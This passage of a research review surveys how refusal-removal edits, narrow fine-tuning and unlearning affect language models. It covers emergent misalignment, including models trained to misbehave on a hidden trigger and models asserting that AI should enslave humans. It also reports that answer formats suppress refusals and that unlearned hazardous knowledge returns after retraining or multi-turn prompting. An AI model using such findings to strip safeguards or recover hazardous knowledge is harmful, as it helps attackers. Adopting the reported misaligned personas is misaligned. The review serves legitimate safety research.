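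The edit was meant to change only safety refusals, but the edited model refused 99% of the prompts in the cyber test. Some developers might welcome that, because the prompts ask for help with cyberattacks or try to abuse a code interpreter, but a security professional might find the model less useful than the original. XSTest, a general test of over-refusal, gave no sign of a problem, as the model's score fell from 42% to 11.5%. The researchers did not test harmless security questions, so we don't know whether the model became too cautious about legitimate security work.

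The retain-set results are also the study's best evidence about modularity. After unlearning with the retain set, Mistral refused 69.5% of cyber requests but only 41% of safety requests. This could not have happened if one signal controlled refusal in every domain and cyber refusals were the easiest to remove, so the model must have been able to treat the two domains differently by the end of training. It may have had domain-specific parts all along, or the retain set may have taught it a distinction it had not previously used.

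The researchers tested the retain set on the same domains it included, so it is unclear how well a retain set protects other domains. They also reported retain-set results only for the safety edit. A developer who wants a more permissive cyber model would need the opposite test, with a cyber edit and a retain set that protects safety.

### Whether other models separate the domains

Experiments that add refusal instead of removing it also suggest that domains share many of the components involved in refusal. *C-ΔΘ* found that strengthening refusal in one category strengthened it in others. It also compared the refusal circuits for five categories in Llama 3.1 8B, each made up of the 20% of components that mattered most for refusing in that category. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.57, compared with about 0.11 for two random selections of that size. However, the method contrasted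 stock phrases of refusal and compliance in every category, so some of the overlap may come from the phrases themselves.

In that experiment, the edits raised Gemma 3 4B's refusals of harmless prompts from 0.4% to between 1.2% and 11.2%. This rise was much smaller than for harmful requests, so refusal did not spread simply because the models refused everything.

Mushtaq and colleagues tested two models with about 7 billion weights each and lacked the computing power to test larger ones. Later work reports removing a very large open model's refusal in a single domain, which implies that refusal is at least partly modular in some models.

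### Fewer refusals and misalignment

Mushtaq and colleagues call the side effects they found emergent misalignment, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats weakened refusal as a related but distinct failure. A model that stops refusing may do what users ask without having acquired harmful aims. Its answers may also not be useful. For example, when asked for instructions for a nail bomb, the unlearned Qwen model agreed but confused the device with nail polish remover.

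The bias results come closer to showing misalignment because they measure what the models said. The test asks questions that the given information can't answer, such as which of two people planted a bomb when both ran from the scene. In one example, a user with a Buddhist friend and a Muslim friend asked which was a religious extremist. The original Qwen model said the information didn't justify calling either of them one, while the model with the safety edit suggested that the Muslim friend might be the stricter one.

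This answer is biased, but it doesn't show that the edit made the model more prejudiced. The original model may have learned the same stereotype but responded that the question had no clear answer. An edit that weakens refusal could also make that response less likely, especially since Son and colleagues found that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge have similar directions. To distinguish more prejudice from more guessing, the researchers would need to look only at the questions where each model chose someone, and compare how often it chose the stereotyped person before and after the edit.

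## Fine-tuning on one narrow subject

Weakened refusal does harm only when a user asks for something harmful. With emergent misalignment, a model gives harmful answers even to harmless questions, often on subjects its narrow training did not cover.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, an experiment first released in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests, as one would expect. It also asserted that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice in reply to ordinary questions.

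To measure misalignment, the researchers asked the models eight open questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values and again for coherence. The researchers discarded answers that scored below 50 for coherence and counted the rest as misaligned if they scored below 30 for values. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. But the researchers had selected those eight questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

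The rate varied by model, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1. The article's supplement reports less of the effect in GPT-4.1-mini, very little in GPT-3.5 and almost none in GPT-4o-mini. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect grows with ability, because a model has to work out what kind of assistant would write such code.

The rate of misaligned answers also varied with the form of the question. It rose when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings, which resemble the training data, even in models that had seemed unaffected. They also trained models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. A low rate of misaligned answers to ordinary chat questions is therefore weak evidence that an edit stayed narrow.

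Two comparisons helped isolate the cause. Models trained on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, which showed that training on code was not enough to cause the problem. Models trained on the same insecure code also did not become broadly misaligned if the user in the training examples had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore proposed that the intent implied by the examples matters more than their content.

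The remaining comparison was with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. These models complied but showed little broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models generally still refused explicit harmful requests. An insecure-code model could therefore score well on a test made up only of harmful requests.

Training on insecure code that was requested for a legitimate reason has not always caused less misalignment than training on unexplained insecure code. When Nadaf compared the two in Qwen2.5 14B, the models trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, against 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on code with an educational purpose. The expected difference did appear in how the first training step would change the probabilities of bad answers, but it was small. The evidence that intent matters comes mainly from more capable models.

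### Persona latents in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect as insecure code by training models on wrong advice about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Correct advice on the same subjects did not have this effect. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a question about making money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

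The researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents to look for what the training had changed. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 latents that had become more active. They then added each latent's direction to the original GPT-4o and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They interpreted these latents by reading the texts that activated each one most.

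The most powerful latent, named "toxic persona," responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to role-play prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The change in this latent's activation also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Several other latents respond to sarcasm or satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

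Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a character that gives such advice, because this makes the fine-tuning examples more probable. The same character is also associated with crime and cruelty, so those tendencies grow too.

This mechanism is shared, but it does not control every effect of the fine-tuning. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased recommendations of illegal acts but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with a satire latent did. The effects also varied by training subject. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. The researchers could partly predict such differences from the latents that had become active,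 but they describe their understanding of the connection as limited.

The toxic persona latent could also serve as an early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

Retraining the insecure-code model on only about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated its misaligned answers, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

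### Safety training and reinforcement learning

Emergent misalignment does not appear to depend on safety training, which might plausibly protect a model or even cause the problem by teaching it what misbehaviour looks like. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request, on bad advice. It became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did after such fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, which had received no chat or safety training.

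Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader scores them, gave a different result. The researchers rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for wrong answers about health, law or cars. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one.

The researchers' explanation is that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. Fine-tuning trains both versions on the same bad examples, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model already produces at least occasionally, and a helpful-only model may produce rewarded answers more often. The comparison is rough because the researchers stopped each run at the last point before its answers became too incoherent, so the models did not all receive the same amount of training.

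The change was sometimes explicit in the models' written reasoning. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT, while the retrained versions sometimes adopted another persona, such as a "bad boy".

Before any training on bad advice, the helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the misalignment test because of a few specific problems, including suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. Fine-tuning on harmless text written by people made the self-harm problem worse. A model can therefore get worse in one sensitive domain without becoming misaligned in general, even when nothing in the new training data is harmful.

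### Removing weights before the training

If emergent misalignment depends on weights that many subjects share, removing those weights before fine-tuning on bad advice should keep the misalignment from spreading to other subjects. Orgad and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), another version of their pruning study. They fine-tuned the models on three sets of bad advice, covering medicine, extreme sports and risky investments.

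The researchers fine-tuned a copy of each model on one set and collected its answers. They used these answers to choose which weights to prune from the original model, with the same scoring method as for harmful answers. Then they fine-tuned the pruned model on bad advice. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was outside the training subject.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment for every training subject. In most cases it also worked across subjects. For example, pruning weights found with bad medical advice could reduce the misalignment caused by training on risky investments. Pruning random weights of similar size did not help. In one example, a user said she was fed up with her husband. The unpruned model, after training on bad medical advice, suggested stealing from him to gain leverage, while the pruned model suggested couples therapy.

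The pruned models still learned to give bad advice on the training subject but were less likely to misbehave elsewhere. To check whether pruning had simply prevented the models from learning anything from the bad examples, the researchers scored how strongly each model showed the narrow behaviour, from 0 to 10, on the same examples they had used to choose the weights. The original models scored at most 0.54. After fine-tuning, the scores were high and almost the same with and without pruning.

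Nadaf ran Qwen2.5 14B on identical answers twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped far more than random ones would, even before any fine-tuning on bad advice. Removing the shared directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

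But removing them also eliminated the narrow behaviour. Nadaf's experiment is therefore good evidence that the shared structure exists before fine-tuning, but it does not show that a model can learn the narrow behaviour without it. Orgad and colleagues' result is better evidence that the two can be separated.

Pruning the weights identified using bad extreme-sports advice also significantly lowered Qwen2.5 14B's scores on coding tests. A developer using pruning to protect a model would therefore need to test abilities unrelated to the bad advice.

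### Why harmful answers seem to need a second mechanism

Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned models from which they had removed the weights behind answers to harmful requests. The removal mostly did not prevent emergent misalignment, which fell in some cases but much less than after pruning aimed at bad advice. It should have prevented it if bad advice about a marriage and instructions for malware relied on the same weights. The researchers conclude that answering harmful requests and emergent misalignment are distinct problems. Betley and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from behaviour alone, since training for one did not produce the other.

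A weak effect is harder to interpret than a strong one, because training on bad advice might partly repair the damage from pruning, as training on harmful examples did. But the models pruned for emergent misalignment went through the same training and remained better behaved, so this training does not always repair the damage. The researchers also pruned more heavily for emergent misalignment, starting from up to two and a half times as many candidate weights, which could explain some of the gap.

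The occasional reductions suggest that the mechanisms are not wholly separate. Still, removing a model's ability to write malware or hate speech would not reliably keep it from giving malicious advice after later training.

### Narrow training that stayed narrow

Two recent models resisted the effect almost completely or in most respects. The researchers behind *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets under the same settings, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour outside the training subject. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had to get worse:

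$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $r$ is the rate of a misbehaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% gives $\Delta = 0.5$, because 20 points is half of the 40 points that remained. The table shows the average over all eight behaviours and the results for four of them. The last column covers requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

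| Model | Average | Deception | Hallucination | Dangerous content | CBRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.730 | 0.643 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.406 | 0.275 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.172 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.200 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.271 | 0.105 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.262 | 0.088 | 0.053 |
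| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.001 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Qwen3.8 27B's overall rate of misbehaviour barely changed, going from 13.5% to 13.7%. The training converged, so the model seems to have fitted the examples. But the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and in this model it reached the attention components in only 16 of 64 layers. The architecture may have limited what the training could change. If so, full fine-tuning on the same data might have broader effects.

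The result for Gemma 4 31B is easier to interpret because the training clearly affected the model. Deception rose by roughly 13 to 23 percentage points, if its starting rate was in the range reported for the eight models. Hallucination, dangerous content and answers about CBRN weapons barely changed, so a side effect can evidently spread to one behaviour without much affecting most of the others.

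Across all eight models, answers about CBRN weapons changed least. This fits Betley and colleagues' observation that misaligned models still refuse explicit harmful requests. The eight models' overall refusal rates changed by at most about 6 points on average. Ministral's high scores may partly reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

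The datasets and settings were the same for every model, but the average change ranged from almost zero to more than half of the maximum possible, so bad training data alone does not determine how far the damage spreads. Model size does not seem to determine it either, contrary to the pattern Betley and colleagues found in OpenAI's models. The two newest models changed least, but release date did not predict the order of the others. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, so small differences between models could be due to random variation in training.

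In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to keep training narrow by changing the learning schedule. None of their strong runs did better on unrelated questions while fitting the training data equally well. This agrees with the earlier finding that training reaches a general solution more easily than a narrow one. The damage varied across questions, and they could predict the scores for individual questions from the model's activations before the narrow training. The original model therefore seems to influence where the damage falls as well as how much there is.

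A single score can hide this unevenness. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical misalignment rates on Betley and colleagues' eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight behaviours. On average, models trained on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18.

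### Losing refusals through ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also weaken safety when nobody has added harmful examples to the training data. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, trained three small models on ordinary tasks and tested them on the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. The table gives the percentage of requests that drew a harmful answer.

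| Training task | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning | 12.4 | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Medical conversations | 38.9 | 1.9 | 12.4 |
| Writing code | 11.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| Using software tools | 3.5 | 0.1 | 8.1 |

Farn and colleagues attribute the damage to forgetting, in which new training overwrites some of what the model learned earlier. This differs from emergent misalignment, in which a model replies maliciously to harmless requests, because the test measures compliance with harmful requests.

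The loss was uneven across domains. Before fine-tuning, Llama gave harmful answers only about malware, political campaigning and privacy. After training on reasoning or medical conversations, it gave some in all 11 categories, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Qwen was also weak on fraud and political campaigning. Llama had already failed occasionally in two of its three worst categories, as one would expect if fine-tuning lowered a shared refusal signal and the weakest refusals failed first. Fraud fits this explanation less well, since Llama had given no harmful answers there before. HEx-PHI has only 30 requests per category, so three extra harmful answers raise a category's rate by 10 percentage points.

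Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones undid much of the damage. In Llama after medical training, it cut the share of harmful answers from 38.9% to 4.1% without hurting performance on the medical task. But some categories did not improve in some of the models, so an average across categories could again hide one that remained unsafe.

More recent work suggests that the subject of the training data matters less than the change in behaviour it teaches. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary harmless data did fairly modest damage to Llama and Qwen models. The damage was much greater when the original model tended to refuse the harmless training requests and fine-tuning taught it to answer them. The model could then also answer harmful requests that were not in the training data.

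Fine-tuning on one narrow subject did not always weaken a model's refusal of other harmful requests. In some cases the model could fit the examples by learning a superficial cue, and its refusals remained largely intact. The original Llama 3.1 8B refused the prompts in two training sets at similar rates, 91% and 94%. It failed to refuse 69% of harmful requests after training on one set, but only 5% after training on the other, which allowed such a shortcut. Both results come from single training runs and count any reply without a refusal phrase, even a useless one, but the gap is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

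Developers who reduce over-refusal by training a model to answer harmless security questions therefore also teach it to replace refusals with answers. If the model learns only to recognise those questions, the effect may stay within cybersecurity, but if it learns to refuse less in general, it could also refuse fewer harmful requests about self-harm and weapons. Wang, Hu and colleagues' main results pool harmful requests of many kinds, so they cannot show in which domains refusals would fall the most.

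## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity

A model that refuses to explain how to make a virus more contagious may still contain that knowledge, and someone who gets past the refusal can obtain it. Developers use unlearning to try to remove the hazardous knowledge itself. Mushtaq and colleagues' edits targeted refusal rather than knowledge.

Researchers use "unlearning" to mean both removing knowledge from a model and changing how it responds. *DualOptim+* (2026), for example, treats safety training as a form of unlearning and judges it by the share of safe answers. A model could do well on that measure by refusing to answer while retaining the knowledge.

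In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) took a small Llama model that had memorised facts about invented authors and added a gate that detects questions about some of them. When the gate detected such a question, one version of the system instructed the model to refuse, and the other rotated the model's activations away from the subject. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much the model had forgotten, the refusing version scored 0.13 and the rotated version 0.68. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the true answer, which an instruction to refuse hardly changes.

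### The WMDP benchmark

A standard test of hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 1,273 four-choice questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. None of the three parts covers self-harm.

Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so WMDP instead covers knowledge that leads up to it, borders on it or is a component of it. To test this proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. A model's accuracy on these was similar to that on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

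A low score suggests that a model lacks knowledge an attacker would need, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan.

### How the 2024 method works

Li and colleagues published WMDP together with an unlearning method called representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It disrupts a model's activations when the model reads hazardous text and tries to leave them alone otherwise:

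1. Collect hazardous texts, in this case biology papers and documents about hacking, and a retain set of ordinary text from Wikipedia.
2. Choose a random direction $u$ of length 1 and keep it fixed.
3. Train the model on the hazardous texts so that its activations at one layer move towards $c\,u$, a point far out along that direction.
4. At the same time, train it on the retain set so that its activations there stay close to those of the original model.
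5. To unlearn two domains, alternate between their texts.

The training minimises a sum of two losses, each averaged over the tokens in the relevant texts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{hazardous}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \, \lVert h_{\text{new}}(\text{retain}) - h_{\text{old}}(\text{retain}) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector at the chosen layer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the training protects ordinary text. Suppose each activation vector has only two numbers, $u$ is (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ is 10, so the target is (6, 8). A hazardous token at (1, 2) starts with a loss of 25 + 36 = 61. Moving it to (5, 7) reduces the loss to 2. If the same training shifts a Wikipedia token from (2, 1) to (2.1, 1) and $\alpha$ is 100, the shift adds 100 × 0.01 = 1, for a total loss of 3.

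Later layers then have trouble processing the unusually large activations. An earlier version of the method pushed activations towards a direction meant to represent a novice's understanding, but Li and colleagues found that only the size of the push mattered, not its direction.

### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Li and colleagues applied unlearning to biology and cybersecurity together in three models. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning, and guessing would score 25. The last five rows come from MMLU, the general-knowledge test.

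| Subject | Zephyr 7B | Yi 34B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (unlearned) | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| Hazardous cyber (unlearned) | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| Hazardous chemistry | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| College biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
| College computer science | 50.0 → 49.0 | 63.0 → 57.0 | 64.0 → 67.0 |
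| Computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |
| All MMLU subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

The models kept most of their accuracy in college biology and computer science, but virology scores fell to about the level of guessing in two models, and computer security scores dropped by 20 to 38 points. Virology and computer security are introductory subjects that a nurse or a network administrator might ask about. The overall MMLU score barely reflects these losses because virology is only one of 57 subjects, so a 26.5-point drop there lowers the average by less than half a point.

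The retain set probably contributed, because it consisted of Wikipedia articles on all sorts of subjects, which give little indication of which facts about viruses the model should keep. Li and colleagues had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but found that RMU worked better when the retain set was unlike the hazardous texts, since similar texts could reteach what the model was supposed to forget. A developer using this method therefore has to trade off thorough removal of hazardous knowledge against protection of neighbouring subjects.

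How far the damage spreads also depends on the unlearning method. *RippleBench* (2025) measured this after models unlearned hazardous biology, using about 353,000 questions on topics at increasing distance from the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became less related. With TAR and GradDiff, it dropped steeply and stayed low even for the most distant topics.

### Whether unlearning one domain affects the other

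Because Li and colleagues unlearned biology and cybersecurity in the same models, their results can't show whether either edit alone would affect the other domain. They did not unlearn chemistry, so it is the closest thing to a control. Its score did not change in Zephyr and fell by 3.2 points in Yi and 0.5 in Mixtral, and with 408 questions even the larger drop could be due to chance. Hazardous knowledge in one domain seems fairly separable from hazardous knowledge in another, at least with this method. The refusal edits in *C-ΔΘ*, by contrast, affected every category. A plausible reason is that chemistry and virology involve different facts, while refusing a question about either may involve much the same mechanism.

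There is little direct evidence on how unlearning biology affects cybersecurity knowledge, or the reverse, because studies that unlearn one tend to test general knowledge instead of the other. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) targets biology and uses part of MMLU to measure what the model retains. Turani and colleagues applied their gated method to cybersecurity alone in Zephyr 7B. Accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 43.1% to 26.5%, and the MMLU score fell from 58.9% to 58.05%, but they report no score for hazardous biology.

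That score would probably have changed little. The system stores directions for the topics to forget, and a gate compares each prompt with those topics and lets the system rotate the activations only if the match is close enough. In the experiments on invented authors, the gate opened for just 1% of unrelated inputs, so most biology questions should reach an unmodified model. A stable score would therefore be due to the gate and would not be evidence about whether the model itself keeps the domains apart.

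The gated method slightly outperformed RMU's published scores of 28.2% on cyber and 57.1% on MMLU, but the comparison is uneven because the RMU model had also unlearned biology. The small drop in MMLU also doesn't rule out serious damage to harmless knowledge of computer security. If accuracy on MMLU's computer security questions had fallen from 65% to the 25% expected from guessing, the average over 57 equally weighted subjects would have fallen by only 40/57, or 0.7 points.

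### Whether the knowledge is gone

The gated method leaves all the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the stored directions restores the original model. Turani and colleagues intend it for models that a company runs on its own computers. RMU changes the weights, but Li and colleagues suggest that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. When they trained an unlearned model further on the hacking texts, its cyber score recovered.

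An analysis by Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, makes it less likely that the model relearned the answers from those texts. They searched the texts supplied for unlearning for keywords from each correct answer, and found at least one keyword for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cyber questions. Many of the cyber matches were also accidental. For example, "special" in the answer to a question about Windows passwords matched "specially" in a document about attacks on phone graphics memory.

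Hu and colleagues inspected five cyber matches and judged one to be genuine. From this they estimate that the texts teach the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cyber questions. Five matches are far too few for such a precise estimate, because one genuine match in five is consistent with anything from almost none of the questions to about a third. Their search also ignored words shorter than seven letters, so it could have missed genuine matches. Still, if the texts teach only a minority of the answers, much of the knowledge that returned after further training must have been in the model all along.

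The same analysis helps explain the damage to computer security. Hu and colleagues' method lowers the probability of particular words in the supplied texts, and it reduced cyber accuracy by only about 3 to 5 points. RMU reduced it far more because it disrupts the model's handling of the whole domain, including material absent from the texts. Li and colleagues wanted it to generalise in this way, but a method that affects hazardous facts outside the texts is also likely to affect harmless ones.

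Ordinary conversation can also recover unlearned answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested several methods for removing hazardous biology knowledge from Llama 3 8B. The original model answered 67% of the questions correctly. Two of the methods, which make hazardous text less probable, lowered the score to about 25%. When the researchers asked these edited models to reconsider, without hinting that the answer was wrong, the scores rose to between 41% and 53%.

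The RMU version's accuracy stayed at 27%, perhaps partly because the model had become rigid. When told that an answer was wrong, it changed the answer only 18% of the time, while the original model nearly always did. But when Pan and Wang ruled out its first wrong answer, it chose correctly from the remaining three 37% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. RMU had therefore at least made the knowledge much harder to reach.

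Three of the other edited models, across Llama and Zephyr, had identical initial scores of 24.90%, as would happen if each always chose the same letter. So a score near 25% can mean that an edit has disrupted how a model picks letters, even if it still knows many of the answers.

### Why a single-letter answer hides refusal

It is even less clear whether unlearning knowledge changes refusal. Li and colleagues measured knowledge and conversational ability, and their scoring could not detect refusals because it compared only the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. In a separate test, they used an automated attack to try to force answers to one biology and one cyber request. The attack worked on the original Yi model, but the unlearned model produced gibberish. A test that looks for refusal phrases would count gibberish as a failure to refuse, so it could show a drop in safety even though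 the model had become less able to help an attacker.

*From Theft to Bomb-Making* (2024) tested models on 100 harmless questions after training them to unlearn harmful answers on related subjects. Llama 3.1 gave detailed, useful replies to 97% of the questions and Mistral to 99%, so unlearning need not make a model refuse every related question. However, the models were trained on harmful answers rather than on scientific texts, which RMU uses.

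WMDP would not reliably show whether unlearning changes refusal, because its multiple-choice format largely suppresses refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) removed the answer choices from all 3,668 WMDP questions, reworded the questions where necessary, and asked Llama 3.1 8B each one ten times and Qwen3 8B eight times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When the questions came with four choices and an instruction to give only a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions they usually refused in open form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

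To find the cause, the researchers took 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly in multiple-choice form. They measured the probability that its reply would begin with "I", which almost always signals a refusal in this model. Showing the four choices left the probability at about 0.5. Also asking for a single letter cut it to about 0.05, whether the request appeared in the user's message or in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice had much less effect.

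The multiple-choice format could cause this drop simply by restricting replies to one letter from A to D, so that they cannot begin with "I". But it also seems to weaken Llama's internal refusal signal. On open questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12, compared with about 0.036 for the multiple-choice versions and 0.03 for harmless prompts.

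The researchers propose that the model selects an answer letter before refusal can build up. In Llama, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, while refusal of open questions grew gradually from about layer 11. Ablating ten attention heads that promote answer letters raised the probability of a refusal from under 0.01 to about 0.05, and ablating random heads did not. This supports the explanation, but most of the refusal did not return in Llama, and none did in Qwen. The evidence that the multiple-choice format affects refusal is much stronger than the evidence for this mechanism.

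A multiple-choice test can miss a model's refusals. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model knows the answers to 60% of hazardous questions and guesses among four options on the rest when it must choose a letter, so it scores 60 + 10 = 70%. When the same questions are open-ended, it refuses 60% of them, whether or not it knows the answers.

| Edit | Multiple-choice accuracy | Open questions refused | Open questions answered correctly |
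|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 60% | 24% |
| Removes most of the knowledge | 28% | 60% | 2% |
| Removes most of the refusal | 70% | 10% | 54% |

The edit that removes refusal more than doubles the number of hazardous questions the model answers correctly, but doesn't change the model's multiple-choice score. Mushtaq and colleagues' cyber edits eliminated about nine in ten cyber refusals, yet they might look just as harmless on WMDP.

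Researchers typically score WMDP by multiple choice. *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, uses multiple-choice accuracy to measure how much hazardous biology and cyber knowledge an edit removes and how much returns after further training. This use of the benchmark is reasonable, but the scores cannot show whether the edit also changed the model's refusal behavior. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend asking open-ended questions as well.

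## Steering one safety behaviour and measuring eight others

An edit to refusal can also change behaviour unrelated to harmful requests, such as whether a model flatters its users. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to measure such effects. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to change one kind of behaviour at a time, then tested the models on 18 datasets covering nine kinds of behaviour, which they call perspectives.

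| Perspective | What the tests look for |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Answering clearly harmful requests |
| Explicit bias | Agreeing with toxic statements about demographic groups |
| Implicit bias | Relying on stereotypes to answer a question |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Contradicting a supplied text, or answering when it lacks the answer |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Inventing facts in reply to questions drawn from Wikipedia |
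| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits, and feigning friendship to keep the user talking |
| Reasoning | Errors on exam questions and on questions about long documents |
| Epistemic integrity | Repeating common misconceptions, or changing a user's opinion when asked only to rephrase it |
| Normative judgement | Errors on simple moral dilemmas, and agreement with left- or right-leaning opinions |

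In the main experiments, the researchers steered models towards less of each kind of bias and hallucination, and towards fewer refusals. They suppressed refusal to see how easily a model loses it and what else changes. They did not strengthen refusal because earlier work had found that adding a refusal direction makes models refuse everything. There was also little to gain, since the unsteered models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

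The study compares five steering methods. DIM and ACE remove a direction from the activations, and ACE then adds it back at its average level on contrasting examples. The other three, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a direction and differ mainly in how they find it.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

*Effectiveness* measures how much of the possible improvement an edit achieved on its target. If $y_d$ is the original score on dataset $d$, $y'_d$ is the score after steering, and the target perspective has $n$ datasets, then

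$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d \,\in\, \text{target}} \frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}$$

For refusal, $y_d$ is the share of harmful requests the model answers, so a high effectiveness means that the edit removed most refusals.

*Entanglement* measures the side effects. It is the root mean square of the changes on the $m$ datasets outside the target:

$$\text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d \,\notin\, \text{target}} (y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

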